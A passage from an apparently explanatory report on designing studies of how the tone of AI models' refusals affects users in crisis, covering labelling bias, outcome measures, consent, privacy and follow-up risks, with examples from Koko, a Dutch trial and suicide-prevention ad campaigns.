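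The correction works only if labelling mistakes are equally common whatever the user did next. A labeller that can see the user's angry reply may be quicker to call the refusal moralizing, which would create or exaggerate a link between moralizing and anger. Researchers can avoid this by showing the labeller only the request and the refusal. Even then, the formula describes what happens on average. Whitcomb and Naimi (2021) distinguish the chance of a mistake from the mistakes in a given dataset, which may by chance be more common for some user reactions than for others.

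A randomized test mostly avoids the problem, because the company knows which version each user got. The company would still need labels to check how often the two versions differed in tone.

### Choosing what to measure

Satisfaction is the easiest outcome to collect, but it is a poor guide to safety. In the Dutch trial, people who read the tailored message were more satisfied and said they were more likely to contact the helpline later, but they were no more likely to click through. On Koko, people in the treatment group were more likely than those in the control group to report using a crisis service, but no more likely to rate the app as good at helping them.

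Stated plans are only a slightly better measure. Among people in Koko's treatment group who had said they were "very likely" to use a crisis service, 69 percent later reported doing so, compared with 43.3 percent of the others. Some people denied being in crisis and told Koko that it had misread their post, but 40.7 percent of the people in this group who answered the follow-up had gone on to use a crisis service.

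Contacting a service is closer to the outcome that matters, but it doesn't guarantee that someone is safe. A caller might wait on hold and hang up, and someone who contacts nobody might be fine. In Ajmani and colleagues' survey of people who had used AI in a crisis, 16 percent went to sleep after the conversation. The researchers considered this less desirable than seeking support, but still a sign that the immediate danger had eased. A study that classified those people as giving up would wrongly count some of them as failures.

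For the pills example, a useful follow-up survey would ask what the person did in the next few hours, including whether they took the pills and how much they had drunk. It would also ask where they looked for advice, whether they mentioned the alcohol and what that source told them. Those answers would cover most of the chain. Hospital records could add the most serious outcomes, but only if researchers could link the records to named users.

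### Consent, privacy and risk

A live test that added reproach to refusals shown to people in danger would be hard to defend, because its purpose would be to see whether the reproach hurts them. Softening the existing default wording is easier to justify, because the control group gets the wording it would have got anyway, and the company could stop the test early if one group was clearly doing worse.

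A softened refusal might be worse for some users. On the search engine Ahmia, messages that stressed harm led more people to click for help than a neutral message did. Whatever their tone, both versions should include the same safety warning and emergency number. The full four-reply experiment therefore can't be run live, because two of its replies contain nothing useful for someone who may have swallowed the pills. Researchers could still test all four with volunteers who aren't in crisis and who can leave at any time.

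Consent is difficult because users who have just read that researchers are studying judgmental refusals will probably notice the judgment and discount it. The Dutch researchers asked for explicit consent, and 36.8 percent of the people they randomized left before the end. Koko relied on its terms of service, which few people are likely to read closely in a crisis. Jaroszewski and colleagues acknowledge that how much users should know about experiments on apps like theirs is an open question.

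The public may be less accepting of such tests. Motherboard reported that Koko also tried using AI to help its users write supportive messages to each other, and dropped the idea after an outcry. A company testing the tone of its refusals could ask users beforehand for consent to studies of how the assistant words its replies, without specifying the wording. It could explain the details afterwards and let people withdraw their data.

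Privacy limits what researchers can learn. In *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads*, Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues (2023) worked only with totals. In one campaign in the United States, Google showed their advertisement 16,505 times, which led to 664 clicks and 101 calls to a suicide hotline. This method didn't require identifying callers, so the researchers couldn't find out what happened to them. Koko was also anonymous, so the researchers didn't know the age or sex of the people in their trial, or whether any of them ended up in hospital.

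A follow-up message can expose a participant if, for example, a parent or partner holding their phone sees "Did you take the pills you asked about?" A safer message would mention only a short survey, with the sensitive questions inside. Researchers who ask about illegal drugs should also collect no more identifying information than they need, because some participants will have good reason to worry about who else might read their answers.
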